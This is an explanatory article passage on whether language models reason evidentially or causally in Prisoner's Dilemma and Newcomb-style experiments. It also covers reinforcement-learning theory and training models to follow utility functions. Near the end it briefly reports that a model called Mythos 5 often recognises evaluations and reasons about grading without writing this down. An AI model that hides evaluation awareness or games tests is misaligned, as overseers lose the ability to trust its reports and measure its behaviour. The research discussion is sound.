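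The six models in the first row behaved roughly as evidential reasoners would. Suppose players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both compete, and if only one competes, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let s be the chance that the other player makes the same choice, and suppose they otherwise make the opposite one. The evidential values are then

V(cooperate) = s × 2 + (1 − s) × 0 = 2s

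V(compete) = s × 1 + (1 − s) × 3 = 3 − 2s

Cooperating is better if s is more than 75%. But a model might instead assume that the other player copies its choice with probability s and otherwise competes regardless. Competing then earns 1 point for certain, and cooperating still earns 2s points on average, so the threshold falls to 50%. In the written reasoning that Kundu and colleagues examined by hand, models most often made the second assumption, and a few made the first.

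The researchers built a general theory on a similar idea. It assumes that all the players have the same plan and that one of them considers departing from it. The similarity score is the chance that another player will depart from the plan in the same way. At 0%, the theory gives the standard solution in game theory, where players act independently. At 100%, the players are exact copies and always choose the plan that is best for all of them. In the models' Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is the only stable plan at any score above 50%. The models' choices changed with the payoffs much as the theory predicts, and fitted it better when the models reasoned for longer.

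This is better evidence of evidential reasoning than Shafir and Tversky got from students in the same game. Some students may have cooperated out of fairness, but these models almost never cooperated without information about similarity. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to search the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The players' own gain was important throughout, while the good of both players seldom came up. As similarity rose, up to 96% of the reasoning included the argument that similar players will choose alike, so each should choose what would be best for both.

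GPT-5.4 mini appears to reason causally. In its written reasoning, it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't control, even at 100% similarity, and to conclude that competing was better whatever the other player did. We couldn't have inferred this from its choices alone, because a model that always competes for no particular reason would make the same choices.

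### Similar at what?

Agreement is evidence about the other player's move only if it concerns something relevant to the game. Kundu and colleagues therefore told five of the models what the score was supposedly based on, such as personality tests, moral dilemmas, difficult exam questions or the Newcomb-like questions. The basis made very little difference, even though the prompt encouraged the models to consider it.

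Two of the supposed bases for the score were random die rolls and coin tosses. Gemini and Claude also cooperated more when these scores were high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored them, though they still cooperated 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. The researchers compare this to superstition and cite a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. The comparison seems slightly unfair at 100%, because two programs that agree on every roll in a long series are probably running the same code from the same starting point, and an evidential reasoner should take that into account. But this doesn't justify cooperating because of modest agreement on coin tosses.

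Other details that should have been irrelevant also affected cooperation. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described how much the players differed instead of how similar they were. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. Claude Haiku's strange drop in cooperation at scores above 80% disappeared once the prompt said what the score was based on, whatever the basis was.

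The researchers also measured how similar the five models actually were. On the Newcomb-like questions, every pair had a similarity of at least 62%. GPT-5.4 mini competed at every level of similarity, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cooperated whenever similarity was high. So models can agree on most questions about decision theory and still play differently.

### What rewards would teach

The theory of reinforcement learning is another way to predict what a trained system will do. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different acts and comes to repeat those that earn the most reward. The previous section's argument that such a learner will end up taking one box assumed that the predictor foresees each individual choice. In 2021 James Bell and colleagues studied predictors that know only the learner's policy, meaning how often it takes each option.

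It matters whether the predictor can predict individual choices or only uses how often the learner makes each one. Suppose a learner currently takes one box in 90% of rounds and both boxes in the other 10%. One predictor predicts each choice with 99% accuracy. Another uses only the 90% rate, so it fills the opaque box in a random 90% of rounds.

| | Predictor foresees each choice | Predictor knows only the policy |
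|---|---|---|
| Average after taking one box | $990,000 | $900,000 |
| Average after taking both | $11,000 | $901,000 |
| What the learner does more often | Takes one box | Takes both |

With the second predictor, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, however often the box is full. The learner therefore takes both boxes increasingly often, and the predictor fills the box less often. Eventually the learner always takes both and gets $1,000 a round, when it could have had $1,000,000 by always taking one.

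Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) summarises. If a learner that estimates the value of each act settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that no other act would bring a higher reward while the predictor still expects that policy. With the second predictor, always taking both boxes is ratifiable, but always taking one is not. The learner may therefore never reach the policy that would earn it the most.

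In some problems, no policy that always chooses the same act is ratifiable. For example, if a predictor puts the money in whichever of two boxes it expects the learner to avoid, a learner that settles on one box has a reason to switch to the other. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each box half the time.

So the same way of learning can produce choices that look evidential or causal, depending on what the predictor knows. This is relevant to language models because copies of the same model share a policy but usually sample their words separately. Suppose a developer trained a model by having it play the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself, with each copy rewarded for its own points. Competing would earn more whatever share of the copies currently cooperated, so training would favour competing. Rewarding the copies for their combined points would favour cooperation. Developers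 mostly train language models by directly adjusting the probabilities of their answers. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this kind of training, but the same comparison of rewards applies.

Designers can also build a learner that avoids the problem. Aryal and colleagues built one that chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result across a set of hypotheses, instead of averaging over the hypotheses by their probabilities. Its hypotheses can allow the contents of the box to depend on its policy, and in Newcomb's problem it learned to take one box. The learner is a small program for simple repeated choices, not a language model, but it shows that designers can partly determine what a system learns in these problems.

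The theory doesn't explain why more skilled language models reject the causal answers. A model can learn arguments about Newcomb's problem from text without receiving a reward for taking a box. The rule that best describes how training changed a model may therefore differ from the rule the model uses to reason about a new problem.

### Training a model to follow a rule

Language models learn from human writing, so one might expect their habits to depend on context as much as people's do. Some evidence supports this. The conversational models became more like people when they read lists of past results. Marks and Vollberg found that even a model trained only to predict text rated gains more strongly than losses, so later training can't be the only source of that pattern. Centaur kept predicting people's usual choices after researchers replaced the instructions.

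But developers can change how a model chooses more directly than anyone can change how a person does. For each utility function they tested, Wang and colleagues generated choices that mostly followed it and trained small models to prefer those choices. After the more effective of two kinds of training, the instruction-following version of Llama matched 91% to 98% of new choices, depending on the function. One function came from prospect theory and counted losses 2.25 times as much as gains, so a developer can train a model either to choose like a person or to maximise payouts. Showing the models up to 40 examples in the prompt had no such effect.

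The trained habits only partly carried over to new tasks. When the models had to choose among four gambles instead of two, this version of Llama matched between 73% and 84% of choices, compared with 25% for guessing. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, training changed the models' answers about money much more than those about health, leisure or ethics. Wang and colleagues trained models to value gambles in a certain way, not to reason causally or evidentially. But if training in either kind of reasoning generalises no better, a model trained to take one box in stories about predictors might still compete with its own copy.

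A model can also write out a theory's calculation, which nobody expects of a person making an everyday choice. If a model writes that the other player will probably copy its move, multiplies the payoffs by that probability and then cooperates, the written reasoning is more direct evidence of how it chose than response times or eye movements are. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may leave out some of what influences it. According to the system card for Mythos 5, the model often recognises that it is being evaluated or reasons about how it will be graded, and it doesn't always write this down. A model that recognises Newcomb's problem as a test may give the answer it expects its developer to approve of.

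Asking a model thousands of times measures precisely what one version does with one set of prompts, but the next version may behave differently, as Opus 5.5 did. Varying the problem in ways that would show which of the two theories a person follows is more useful. Kundu and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation, the payoffs and the description, but they didn't vary the causal structure while keeping the correlation the same.

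That test would be easy to run. A researcher could tell a model that the other player will see its move and then make the same move 80% of the time. With the payoffs used above, both theories recommend cooperating, because the model's move influences the other player's. If the researcher instead says that the two players merely choose alike 80% of the time, only the evidential theory recommends cooperating. If GPT-5.4 mini follows the causal theory, it should cooperate in the first case and compete in the second. If it competes in both, it probably competes regardless of what the causal theory recommends.

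DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 look most like evidential reasoners, since they switched sharply to cooperating as similarity rose and mostly ignored scores based on dice and coins. An evidential reasoner should cooperate in both cases, but so would a model that cooperates whenever it reads that another player will probably make the same choice. To tell the two apart, the researcher could keep the 80% chance that the players choose alike and raise the reward for competing alone from 3 points to 5. Cooperating would still be worth 1.6 points, but competing would be worth 1.8, so an evidential reasoner would compete.
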